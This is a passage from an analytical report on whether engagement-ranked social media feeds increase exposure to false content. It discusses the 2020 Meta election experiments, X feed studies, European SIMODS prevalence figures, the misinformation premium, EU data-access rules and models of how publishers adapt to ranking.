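People who choose a chronological feed differ from people who keep the ranked one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that users who already had X's chronological feed before the experiment were older, better educated and more likely to use the site for serious news. If these users saw fewer false posts, the cause could be the feed or the kind of people who choose it. Random assignment removes this ambiguity because, in a large sample, it gives both groups about the same mix of people, even in traits nobody measured. Any later difference larger than chance would likely produce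 must then come from the feed.

The answer applies to a few people who switch while everyone else keeps the ranked feed. Let Y(a, b) be the share of low-credibility posts that participants see when their own feed is of type a and everyone else's is of type b, with R for ranked and C for chronological. An experiment estimates the first of these quantities, but a platform that wanted to abolish ranking would need to know the second:

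Effect of switching a few users = Y(C, R) − Y(R, R)

Effect of switching everyone = Y(C, C) − Y(R, R)

Switching some users to a chronological feed has different effects from switching everyone, because participants still see posts that their friends found in ranked feeds and reshared, and because publishers still write for the ranking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* calls these "general equilibrium" effects. Ravi Iyer, who worked for more than four years on Facebook's effects on society, and Juliana Schroeder argue in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (2023) that they may be the largest effects of all, since engagement-based ranking rewards politicians and publishers for divisive material. Measuring them by experiment would mean assigning whole communities to different platforms for years, which nobody can do.

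### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The largest of these experiments came from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics, who had the final say over what they published. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, recruited adults in the United States through invitations at the top of their feeds. Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, reports a sample of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, some participants kept the normal ranked feed and the others got a chronological one.

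The table uses figures from *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The last column applies each percentage change to the share in the ranked feed.

| Type of content | Share of ranked feed | Change in chronological feed | Share of chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
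| Untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% | 1.6% |
| Political content, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Uncivil content, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |

Facebook's ranked feed showed people 41% less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did. This is strong evidence against the simple claim that ranking shows people more falsehood. The ranked feed also showed them nearly twice as much uncivil content, so a feed can promote hostility while limiting untrustworthy sources.

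The difference is smaller when measured in number of posts, because the chronological group spent less time on Facebook. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time there than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, or about 21% less than the ranked group. If both groups saw the same number of posts per minute, the chronological group saw about 34% more posts from untrustworthy sources, rather than 69% more. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Prithvi Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, where the experiment didn't measure what they saw.

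Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political polarization, knowledge or other attitudes. A null result over three months is weak evidence about years of use, though Meta took the findings as support for its view that its platforms do not drive polarization. Iyer and Schroeder note that strongly held attitudes rarely respond to a brief change in one source of information. Facebook's own researchers had found in an earlier test that substantial changes to the ranking did not affect users' general well-being, and they concluded that surveys should cover specific experiences instead. Even the experiment in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, which cut exposure to such sources by about 70%, had no measurable effect on attitudes.

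### Emergency measures in the control group

Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims about voter fraud. These altered the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues used as their control, so for part of the experiment it was not Facebook's usual feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported the changes.

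To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that records how often users viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of those views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. The drop was similar when they used a second set of source ratings. They concluded that the emergency changes might explain a considerable part of the gap between the two feeds.

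Even so, an effect of this size would not explain the whole gap between the feeds. If the changes cut the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked share without them would have been 2.6 ÷ 0.76 = 3.4%, still 22% below the chronological feed's 4.4%. The adjustment would be smaller if the changes began on 3 November, because they would then have covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days. To explain the whole gap, they would have had to cut the ranked share by 41% throughout the experiment.

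However, the 24% drop could understate the effect of the changes, because Bagchi and colleagues note that election misinformation may have surged at the same time. Their dataset also covers links, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts by untrustworthy sources. The public doesn't know when most of the 63 changes began or what each one did. Some of them probably affected both groups, since stopping a rumour from spreading also keeps it out of chronological feeds.

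Guess and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but this does not fully answer the objection, because readers could not have known that the system had changed during the study. Several of the same researchers, including Guess, later examined the period in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024). They found that the spread and reach of misinformation fell sharply when Facebook moderated most aggressively, and that the emergency measures were probably part of the reason. The academics among them asked Meta for more details of the measures but did not receive them. David Lazer, one of the lead researchers, told Northeastern University that Facebook had "pressed many buttons" and that nobody could say which one mattered.

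Both sides therefore agree that a platform can quickly reduce exposure to misinformation. Facebook later withdrew the measures, and Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who say it did so for the sake of growth.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Guess and colleagues could test only the effect of losing a ranked feed, because their participants already had one. Gauthier and colleagues studied X in 2023, and about a quarter of their sample was already using the chronological feed, so they could also test the effect of gaining a ranked feed. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, without X's cooperation. They assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks between July and September, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

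The table compares people who started with the same feed. Each figure is the percentage of a group for whom the statement was true at the end.

| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, moved to ranked | Began ranked, stayed | Began ranked, moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
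| Viewed Ukraine's president unfavourably | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the ranking on produced a statistically significant change in all four rows, while switching it off produced none. People who moved to the ranked feed ended up close to those who had been using it all along. An overall index of political views shifted slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations, in a conservative direction. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two sides.

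Gauthier and colleagues had some participants run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, to see what the ranking promoted. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Posts by news organizations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, while posts by political activists appeared 27% more often. The ranking demoted both liberal and conservative news outlets, but it raised conservative posts by 20% and liberal ones by only 3%. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain (2026) that the political shift could be a by-product of ranking for attention, because the most engaging political posts on X at the time happened to be conservative.

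The asymmetry most likely arises because people keep following accounts they discover through the ranked feed. Participants who were switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one began following more conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed chronological throughout. A user who then switched the ranking off would still see posts from those accounts. People who choose a chronological feed may also be easier to influence for some other reason. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics without changing the result, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

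Lasting effects of this kind complicate every experiment that switches a ranking off. If Facebook's ranking had led people to follow untrustworthy pages in earlier years, a chronological feed in 2020 would have shown them everything those pages posted. Guess and colleagues would have counted that exposure as an effect of the chronological feed, though the ranking had helped cause it. Nobody knows how often this happened on Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues classified accounts by politics and type, so their experiment doesn't show whether X's ranking led people to follow accounts that spread falsehoods.

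### How reliable the news was on X

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) rated the news itself in a smaller experiment, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*. In November and December 2023, they tracked 243 US users of X for up to three weeks. A browser extension recorded each user's usual feed for a week, restricted the user to either the ranked or the chronological feed for the next week, and then switched them to the other. Comparing each person with themselves makes a small sample more informative, because lasting differences between people cancel out.

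Wang and colleagues identified tweets with links to news sites and looked up each site in a commercial database of reliability scores, which range from 0 to 64. The ranked feed showed less extreme and less like-minded sources than the chronological feed, the opposite of what they had expected. They had also expected its sources to be less reliable. The paper's abstract describes them as "slightly more reliable", but that difference was not statistically significant.

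The amount of news people saw changed much more clearly. Links to news made up 3.26% of the tweets people saw in their chronological week and 0.94% in their ranked week, a fall of 71%. If the mix of reliable and unreliable sites stayed the same, links to unreliable sites also fell by 71% as a share of tweets. As in Duskin and colleagues' audit of Twitter, the drop in links does not show what happened to rumours in tweets without links, which Wang and colleagues did not measure.

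An average score can also hide changes at the bottom of the scale. If ranking replaced a few middling sources with one excellent site and one that invents stories, the average might not change. The extension worked only on desktop computers. The results also include tweets people saw outside the two main feeds, such as on profile pages, which probably made the difference between the weeks look smaller than the difference between the feeds.

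### Separating engagement from the filters

Neither Guess and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues found that ranked feeds exposed people to more low-credibility sources than chronological feeds did. Facebook's ranked feed clearly showed people less from such sources, and on X the average reliability of the news was about the same in both feeds. But a platform's ranked feed does more than sort by predicted engagement. In 2020 Facebook also had a standing policy against "repeat offenders". If fact-checkers found false posts by a page twice within 90 days, or by a group three times, Facebook reduced the visibility of its later posts.

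The comparison with a chronological feed measures engagement ranking and filters together:

share in ranked feed ÷ share in chronological feed = e × f

Here e is the factor by which sorting by engagement changes the share of low-credibility content, and f is the factor by which the filters change it. The Facebook experiment gives e × f = 2.6 ÷ 4.4, or about 0.59. Very different combinations fit that result:

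| If the filters cut the share by | f | e | Sorting by engagement alone would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.74 | cut it by 26% |
| 41% | 0.59 | 1.00 | leave it unchanged |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.48 | raise it by 48% |

Two rough estimates suggest that the filters may have been strong enough to account for the whole gap. The rise of up to 30% in views of dubious posts during the 2021 News Feed fault implies a factor of 1 ÷ 1.3 = 0.77, and Bagchi and colleagues' estimate for the emergency measures gives 0.76. Their product is 0.58, which would leave e at about 1. The estimates come from different years and kinds of content, and the filters may overlap, so they don't show that engagement ranking was harmless. The experiment is compatible with an effect in either direction.

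The filters are especially important because of how Guess and colleagues labelled sources. According to Bagchi and colleagues, the study counted an account as untrustworthy if it had two or more reports against it. Facebook was probably already demoting many of these accounts for repeated false posts. The experiment therefore tested the ranking on the low-credibility sources it was best able to demote, and provides less evidence about newer sources that fact-checkers had not yet caught.

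The result also depends on which posts can appear in the chronological feed. Iyer and Schroeder argue that a feed of friends' original posts would perform very differently from one that also includes everything from a user's pages and groups.

A platform could assign users to ranked or chronological feeds, each with or without the quality filters. Comparing the two feeds with filters would show what sorting by engagement adds. In the closest published test, another experiment from the 2020 collaboration, researchers removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds and left the rest of the ranking in place. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. Facebook's ranked feed therefore showed less of this content than a chronological feed did, but more than the same ranking without reshares. Removing reshares also cut political news by more than half and left people knowing less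 about current events, because reshared posts came from trustworthy sources even more often than from untrustworthy ones.

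## Platform-wide data on how much false content people see

If an experiment shows that one feed contains 69% more content from untrustworthy sources than another, the importance of that difference depends on how common such content is to begin with. Two large measurements of this seem to conflict. Fact-checkers in Europe judged about 25% of the TikTok posts and 15% of the Facebook posts they examined to be false or misleading. In the United States, a study of all active adult accounts found that untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw.

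### Sampling what Europeans view

The European figures come from SIMODS, a project led by the fact-checking organization Science Feedback. The project published its first results in September 2025. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* followed in March 2026, using data from October 2025. Both measurements cover six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain.

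The team searched each platform for about 100 terms per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half of the terms were neutral, such as "migrants". The others were ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". The second round of searches found about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views.

After a language model had removed irrelevant posts, the team drew 500 posts for each platform in each country. A post's chance of selection was proportional to its views, so the sample reflects what people watched, not what accounts published. Fact-checkers then labelled every post. When two of them judged the same post independently, they agreed 85% of the time. The team calculated:

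prevalence = false or misleading posts ÷ (false or misleading + credible + unverifiable posts) × 100%

Unverifiable posts are mostly opinions. The formula leaves out posts about other subjects, abusive posts, and "borderline" posts, which support a misleading story without making an outright false claim. A second measure adds abusive and borderline posts to both the numerator and the denominator.

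| Platform | False or misleading | False, misleading, borderline or abusive |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 43.2% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 33.6% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 31.8% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 16.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 4.1% |

If the total included borderline and abusive posts, TikTok's 25% would fall to about 19%. The 25% was up from about 20% in the spring of 2025. YouTube's figure had also risen, from about 8.5%, while the other platforms showed no significant change. Prevalence also differed widely by country, and on TikTok it was about 17% in Spain and 39% in France. Health accounted for 43% of the false or misleading posts, and the most common message was that diet or folk remedies can treat major diseases.

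The choice of search terms probably inflates these figures. The team dropped any ambiguous or misinformation-related term whose first 20 results contained no viral misinformation, so about half of the searches were sure to lead to popular false posts. Weighting by views can't fully correct for this, because a post that no search found could not be selected. On Facebook and Instagram, Meta's research tool supplied posts only from large or verified accounts, which leaves out most of what friends post. The fact-checkers also counted misleading claims, so the share of strictly fabricated posts is probably lower.

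The differences between platforms don't isolate the effect of ranking, because platforms also differ in who posts, what they post about and what the company removes. LinkedIn ranks its feed too, yet had very little false content.

### The misinformation premium

Science Feedback also compared engagement with low-credibility and high-credibility accounts. It counted an account as low-credibility if it had shared at least two false or misleading posts during the study, and as high-credibility if at least 95% of its posts were trustworthy. It drew the accounts from a list of the 50 most-viewed relevant accounts for each platform and language, and from a list of accounts that fact-checkers already knew. The "misinformation premium" is the average number of likes, comments and shares per post per 1,000 followers for low-credibility accounts, divided by the same figure for high-credibility accounts.

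The last two columns of this table are ratios of the published averages. The final column compares accounts with similar numbers of followers and gives the lowest and highest ratios across the size groups.

| Platform | Low-credibility average | High-credibility average | Premium | Premium at similar account size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 8.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 | 2.4 to 6.6 |
| X | 11.9 | 1.26 | 9.4 | 2.8 to 28.5 |
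| Facebook | 4.8 | 0.62 | 7.7 | 4.2 to 8.1 |
| Instagram | 13.3 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 to 4.6 |
| TikTok | 27.0 | 12.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 to 2.2 |
| LinkedIn | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

In its text, Science Feedback reports premiums of about 11 for YouTube, 10 for X, 9 for Facebook, 4 for Instagram and 2 for TikTok, and no premium for LinkedIn. The figures for Instagram and Facebook don't match its averages. The published 95% intervals allow a premium of at most 3.5 for Instagram (14.5 ÷ 4.2) and 8.4 for Facebook (5.1 ÷ 0.61), so about 3 and 8 are safer figures.

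Account size explains part of the premium. Large accounts usually get less engagement per follower, and high-credibility accounts are larger. On YouTube, high-credibility accounts average 1.5 million followers, compared with 440,000 for low-credibility accounts. Among YouTube accounts of similar size, the premium is always well below 11. On TikTok, it disappears except among the largest accounts. On LinkedIn, it reverses, with credible accounts getting more than twice as much engagement per follower in both size groups. Science Feedback describes this difference as not significant, although the 95% intervals don't overlap. On Facebook, Instagram and X, the premium remains in every size group.

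The premium on X rose from about 4 in the first wave to about 10 in the second. The team followed the same accounts from one wave to the next and found no significant difference between the two groups in how their engagement changed, so the rise may come from changes in which accounts were on the list rather than a rapid deterioration. For the most-viewed accounts on X, the team also had to use posts from January 2026, because the site's interface did not reach back to October.

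### Views per follower and engagement per view

A high premium could mean that a platform shows low-credibility posts to more people, or that the people who see them react more. For any post:

engagement per follower = views per follower × engagement per view

The team could get complete view counts only for YouTube, X and TikTok. Low-credibility accounts received about five times as many views per follower on YouTube and X, and about twice as many on TikTok. Dividing the premiums by these ratios shows how engagement per view differed between the two groups. It was about twice as high for low-credibility posts on YouTube and X, and about equal on TikTok. So if both groups had received the same number of views per follower on X, the premium there would still have been about 2.

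Only views per follower reflect how widely posts spread, and that depends on more than ranking. Users also find posts through searches, links on other sites and messages from friends. A newspaper may have fewer views per follower because some followers stopped using the platform years ago, or because it posts 50 times a day and each post gets a smaller share of its followers' attention.

The way the team selected accounts may also have raised views per follower for low-credibility accounts, which are smaller. A newspaper with five million followers can be among the 50 most-viewed accounts even if its posts get ordinary reach, but an account with 50,000 followers gets there only if its posts spread unusually widely. A list that the fact-checkers drew up separately produced broadly similar premiums, which is reassuring, though fact-checkers are also more likely to notice accounts whose posts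 spread.

Science Feedback calls the premium an indicator of algorithmic amplification. One would expect this result if rankings reward posts that draw reactions, because more engagement per view would then lead to more views. But there is no baseline, such as the views the same posts would have received in a chronological feed.

A per-follower premium also doesn't imply a larger audience. On X, low-credibility accounts had an average of 115,000 followers, about a ninth as many as high-credibility ones. With five times the views per follower, their posts would get roughly half as many views, which fits Li and Gao's finding that low-credibility posts on X received fewer impressions. The follower gap may be closing on X, where low-credibility accounts gained 1.4% a month and high-credibility ones 0.4%. On TikTok, high-credibility accounts grew faster, by 4.3% compared with 1.6% for low-credibility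 ones.

### Advertising income and AI-generated posts

Platforms can also reward false content by paying its authors a share of advertising income. On YouTube, 81% of the low-credibility channels large enough to qualify appeared to earn money this way, compared with 90% of high-credibility channels. On Facebook, the shares were 22% and 51%. The researchers estimated these figures from outside the platforms. They counted a YouTube channel as earning if at least three of its last ten videos carried ads, and for Facebook they used a published list that covers only video. They found no usable data for the other four platforms.

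In the second wave, the fact-checkers also noted which false or misleading posts contained AI-generated images or video. The share was 24% on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X, 2.6% on Instagram and zero on LinkedIn. More than half of these posts on TikTok and YouTube were about health. One YouTube channel consisted entirely of videos of an invented doctor, "Isabela Navarro", who claimed in one of them that honey can raise testosterone in humans. The channel had 27,800 subscribers, and the video had 61,700 views. In most of the other data, strictly fabricated content like this can't be separated from misleading claims.

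Only 16.5% of the AI-generated posts had a visible label. Science Feedback also reports labels on 14% of such posts on TikTok, 1.8% on Facebook, 0.9% on YouTube and none elsewhere. These can't all be rates for each platform, because the overall rate would then be at most 14%. They add up to 16.7%, close to the overall rate, so each is probably a share of all the AI-generated posts found on any platform. If so, more than 14% of the AI-generated posts on TikTok were labelled.

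### What American users saw in 2020

*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, which Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues published in July 2026, used Meta's records of what people saw, covering 231 million adult accounts on Facebook and 200 million on Instagram. A page, group, website or Instagram account counted as untrustworthy if Meta's outside fact-checkers had found it spreading misinformation at least twice.

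Such sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. About 53 million Facebook accounts, or 23%, received nearly 80% of the content from these sources. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) adds that untrustworthy sources supplied at least 14% of what the most exposed 2.5% of Facebook users saw. It also reports that most exposure came from sources people followed, not from recommendations or reshares. Recommendations therefore can't account for most of the exposure, but ranking could still have contributed, because it also affects which posts from followed pages appear near the top.

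The researchers then ran an experiment with nearly 16,000 consenting users. For three months around the 2020 election, they removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of these users, which cut exposure in the feed by about 70%. According to AdNews, users' average daily views of such content fell by only a little over half, perhaps because people still came across some of it outside the feed. Facebook users went from 5.6 views a day to 2.6, and Instagram users from 22.9 to 10.6.

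On each platform, the researchers looked for ten kinds of change, including changes in people's polarization, trust in the media, belief in false claims, and ability to recognize false claims. They found no measurable change, even among people who had previously seen the most untrustworthy content, though the estimates for that group were less precise.

### Criticisms of the American study

In an article republished by the University of Technology Sydney, Marian-Andrei Rizoiu praises the study but argues that it shows only that exposure to "detected repeat offenders" was rare. Meta's partners published roughly 300 US fact-checks in January 2020. Software matched their verdicts to similar posts and labelled about 180 million pieces of content over the year, and anything the system missed counted as trustworthy.

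AAAS's *Studied on social media* describes a study of vaccine content which found that factual but misleading posts, which fact-checkers had not flagged, increased vaccine hesitancy far more than flagged misinformation did. According to Rizoiu, their total effect was an estimated 46 times as large. That total depends on how many people saw the posts as well as how persuasive they were, so it doesn't mean that each misleading post was 46 times as persuasive. Because these posts were factually accurate, the finding adds little to the evidence on fabricated ones.

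Rizoiu also points out that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The participants were volunteers, and Meta's emergency election measures had already reduced misinformation in the control group's feeds. The null result is therefore good evidence only that removing known offenders' posts for three months did not quickly change people's minds.

Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, and all the data came through Meta. The lead academics took no money from the company, but outsiders couldn't have run the study without its permission. The results may also be out of date, because in April 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and the system of strikes that identified untrustworthy sources. The researchers warn that exposure could now increase considerably.

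### How 1% and 15% can both be right

The European and American percentages have different denominators. Suppose a Facebook user sees 1,000 posts. Of these, 920 are about family, sport, entertainment and similar subjects, and 80 are about health, war, climate, migration or politics. Twelve of the 80 are false or misleading.

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All posts in the feed | 12 ÷ 1,000 | 1.2% |
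| Posts on contested subjects | 12 ÷ 80 | 15% |

The first result is close to the American figure for Facebook, and the second is close to the European one. The 1.2% is more useful for judging how much of a person's time on Facebook goes to false content, and the 15% for judging how reliable posts about vaccines or the war in Ukraine are. At 1.2%, a user who sees 250 posts a day still sees about 1,100 false posts a year.

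The number of contested posts in this example is invented. In the 2020 Facebook experiment by Guess and colleagues, political content made up 13.5% of the ranked feed. If 15% of that political content had been false, it would have made up about 2% of the feed, still much closer to the American figure than to the European one.

The American figure is a median, so unequal exposure lowers it further. Suppose that 100 people see 1,000 posts each and that 2% of all these posts, or 2,000, come from untrustworthy sources. If 23 people see 80% of those 2,000 posts, they see about 70 each, or 7% of their feed. The median person is among the other 77, who see about five each, or about 0.5% of their feed, a quarter of the average.

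The choice of denominator also changes the figures for the users most exposed to untrustworthy sources. Among the top 2.5%, these sources made up at least 14% of all posts seen, but Rizoiu reports that they supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content seen from pages and groups.

Both measurements can be right because they use different denominators, but that may not explain the whole gap. The studies also cover different countries and years, and the American study labelled sources while the European one labelled individual posts.

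### The argument that exposure is low

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that public debate exaggerates the problem by citing large view counts without comparing them to total views. They cite a news report that a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden had more than 17 million views. In early 2023, the 20 most-viewed posts on Facebook in the US together had 776 million views, or 0.04% of all views on the platform that quarter. By contrast, Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

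They also stress that exposure is concentrated. Around the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. The American study of 2020 later found a similar but less extreme pattern. This confirmation isn't entirely independent, because Brendan Nyhan and Emily Thorson are authors of both papers.

They also point out that engagement counts can make false content look more common than it is, because engagement is mostly public while most reading is private. This applies directly to the misinformation premium. In one study, fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that Facebook users had shared publicly at least 100 times, but 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

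Budak and colleagues also argue that users' demand does more than algorithms to expose people to false and extreme content. They point out that only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations in one study led to videos from extremist channels, and that many people reached such videos through subscriptions or links from other sites. This part of their case is weaker because, as they acknowledge, the effects of demand and algorithms are hard to separate.

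Critics reply that these studies undercount false content. *Visual misinformation is widespread on Facebook, and often undercounted by researchers* (Yang, Hindman and Davis, 2023) argues that earlier research focused on links to fake news sites and missed the larger problem of misleading images. Budak and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that fact-checkers miss many sites and posts.

Critics also say beliefs are the wrong outcome to measure. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. Budak and colleagues similarly mention that social media could push news producers towards sensational or highly partisan content.

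The evidence on beliefs mostly supports Budak and colleagues. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) followed two large groups of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. Magdalena Wojcieszak, who worked on the 2020 study, said in the University of Warsaw's *content exposure on social media* that people who encounter untrustworthy content already hold strong views, which may lead them to seek it out.

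A small group can be seriously harmed even when average exposure is low. The most exposed 2.5% of American Facebook users amount to nearly six million accounts. Budak and colleagues want platforms to report exposure for such groups as well as for typical users. They also expect exposure to be higher outside the US and Western Europe, where companies invest less in moderation. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours working against false or misleading content, only 13% of them outside the US.

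### What platforms must disclose in the EU

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, these services must give qualifying researchers access to public data, such as posts and view counts, for studies of risks to society. Researchers who pass an official vetting process can also request non-public data.

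From December 2024, the SIMODS team asked all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 public posts per language, and Science Feedback reports that only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube gave access to tools that can search for posts by keyword or date but can't draw a random sample. Meta did not reply, so the team used the company's existing research library. X refused in January 2025, saying the project did not meet the law's requirements on systemic risk. The team appealed and later applied again, but had received no answer by February 2026.

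In January 2026 the team used the second route to ask each platform how much selected accounts earned and whether particular posts had contributed to that income. No platform had responded when the team published its results two months later.

A separate Code of Conduct on Disinformation commits its signatories to reducing the spread and funding of false content. Since July 2025 it has served as a benchmark for judging whether platforms comply with the Digital Services Act. Earlier that year, however, several platforms had withdrawn from some of its commitments on advertising income.

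The missing data would settle some of the disagreements about exposure. With a random sample of everything users saw, researchers could calculate the share of false posts both in the whole feed and among posts on contested subjects, for the same people. If the platform also recorded whether each view came from a followed account, a reshare, a search or a recommendation, researchers could work out how much of the fivefold gap in views per follower on X and YouTube comes from recommendations.

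## How publishers and posters adapt to the ranking

Publishers can see how many people view and react to each post, and many use these counts to decide what to post next. A ranking therefore selects among existing posts, which is the effect that audits measure, and also influences which posts people make. This second effect can make a proxy fail even if nobody changes the formula, as when the help-desk staff in the earlier example learn to cut difficult calls short.

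### How rewards change the supply of posts

Suppose a ranking gives extra views to insulting posts because they draw many replies. The publishers of those posts notice the extra views, or the advertising income that comes with them, and write more insults. Competitors copy them, while publishers who refuse lose part of their audience and may give up. The ranking then selects from a pool that contains more insults than before. Publishers can adapt this way without knowing the scoring formula, by repeating whatever worked last time.

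A simple model shows how this builds up. Let s be the share of insulting posts in the pool, and let the ranking give each of them a times as many views as any other post. If publishers divide next month's posts between the two kinds in proportion to this month's views, then:

s_next / (1 − s_next) = a × s / (1 − s)

The table starts with a pool in which 5% of posts are insulting and sets a to 1.2. The chronological feed shows the pool as it is.

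| Months | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.9% | +19% |
| 5 | 11.6% | 13.6% | +17% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 28.1% | +14% |

After ten months, the ranked feed contains nearly five times the original share of insults, yet an audit that used the chronological feed as its baseline would find that amplification had fallen. The chronological feed is a poor baseline here because it draws on the pool of posts that the ranking has changed. Real publishers would respond less mechanically, since readers tire of insults, advertisers object to them and many journalists won't write them.

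### What BuzzFeed and political parties told Facebook

The most direct testimony about this process is an email, described by Hagey and Horwitz, that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, sent to a Facebook official in autumn 2018. Facebook had switched earlier that year to MSI, which rewarded comments and reshares. Peretti pointed to a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company had trouble reaching an audience with posts on self-care and animals. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

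In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported similar complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the party's posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement.

These accounts are valuable because they come from people who made the decisions. But the Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their tone. The complaints are also about divisive and negative posts, which may still be accurate. Only Peretti mentions anything close to false content, listing "junky science" among the kinds of post that did well.

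Facebook based the MSI weights partly on tests of how extra likes and comments affected how much people posted. The tests did not measure whether the content of the posts changed.

### A model in which extreme readers react more

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models the half of the loop in which readers' reactions determine what later readers see. Readers want to know the answer to some question, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their opinions and the positions of the available news items both follow bell curves centred on the true answer. Before clicking, a reader can tell only which side an item is on. Most readers prefer items on their own side, and all are more likely to click on items near the top of the list.

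After clicking, a reader may "highlight" the item by liking or sharing it, but only if its position is close to the reader's opinion. A click adds 1 to the item's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η. The next reader sees the items ranked by popularity, so η is the weight the ranking gives a like or share relative to a click.

The result depends on who highlights. Germano and colleagues assume that readers with extreme opinions do so more often. In the simplest version of their formula, a reader whose opinion is d standard deviations from the truth is willing to highlight with probability:

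P(d) = 1 − e^(−d²/2)

The table applies this formula to a bell curve of readers. For comparison, the last column shows the results if every reader has the same 20% chance.

| Distance from the truth (d) | Readers, for every 1,000 at the centre | Chance of being willing to highlight | Willing readers | Willing readers at a uniform 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 607 | 39% | 239 | 121 |
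| 2 | 135 | 86% | 117 | 27 |
| 3 | 11 | 99% | 11 | 2 |

Moderate readers are the most numerous, but they rarely react. Under this formula, an item gets the most highlights per click if its position is about 1.2 standard deviations from the truth, on either side. Germano and colleagues show that an item's expected clicks depend on its highlights per click, μ(y), and on the share of items at its position, f(y):

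clicks at position y ∝ (1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

When η is zero, clicks follow the bell curve of available items and cluster around the truth. As η rises, clicks shift towards two peaks, one on each side of the truth. In a simulation, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the items people clicked from 2.4 to 3.6. The gap between what the two sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, so a platform that maximized engagement would choose a high η. Germano and colleagues propose taxing platforms on each like or share to make a lower η more profitable.

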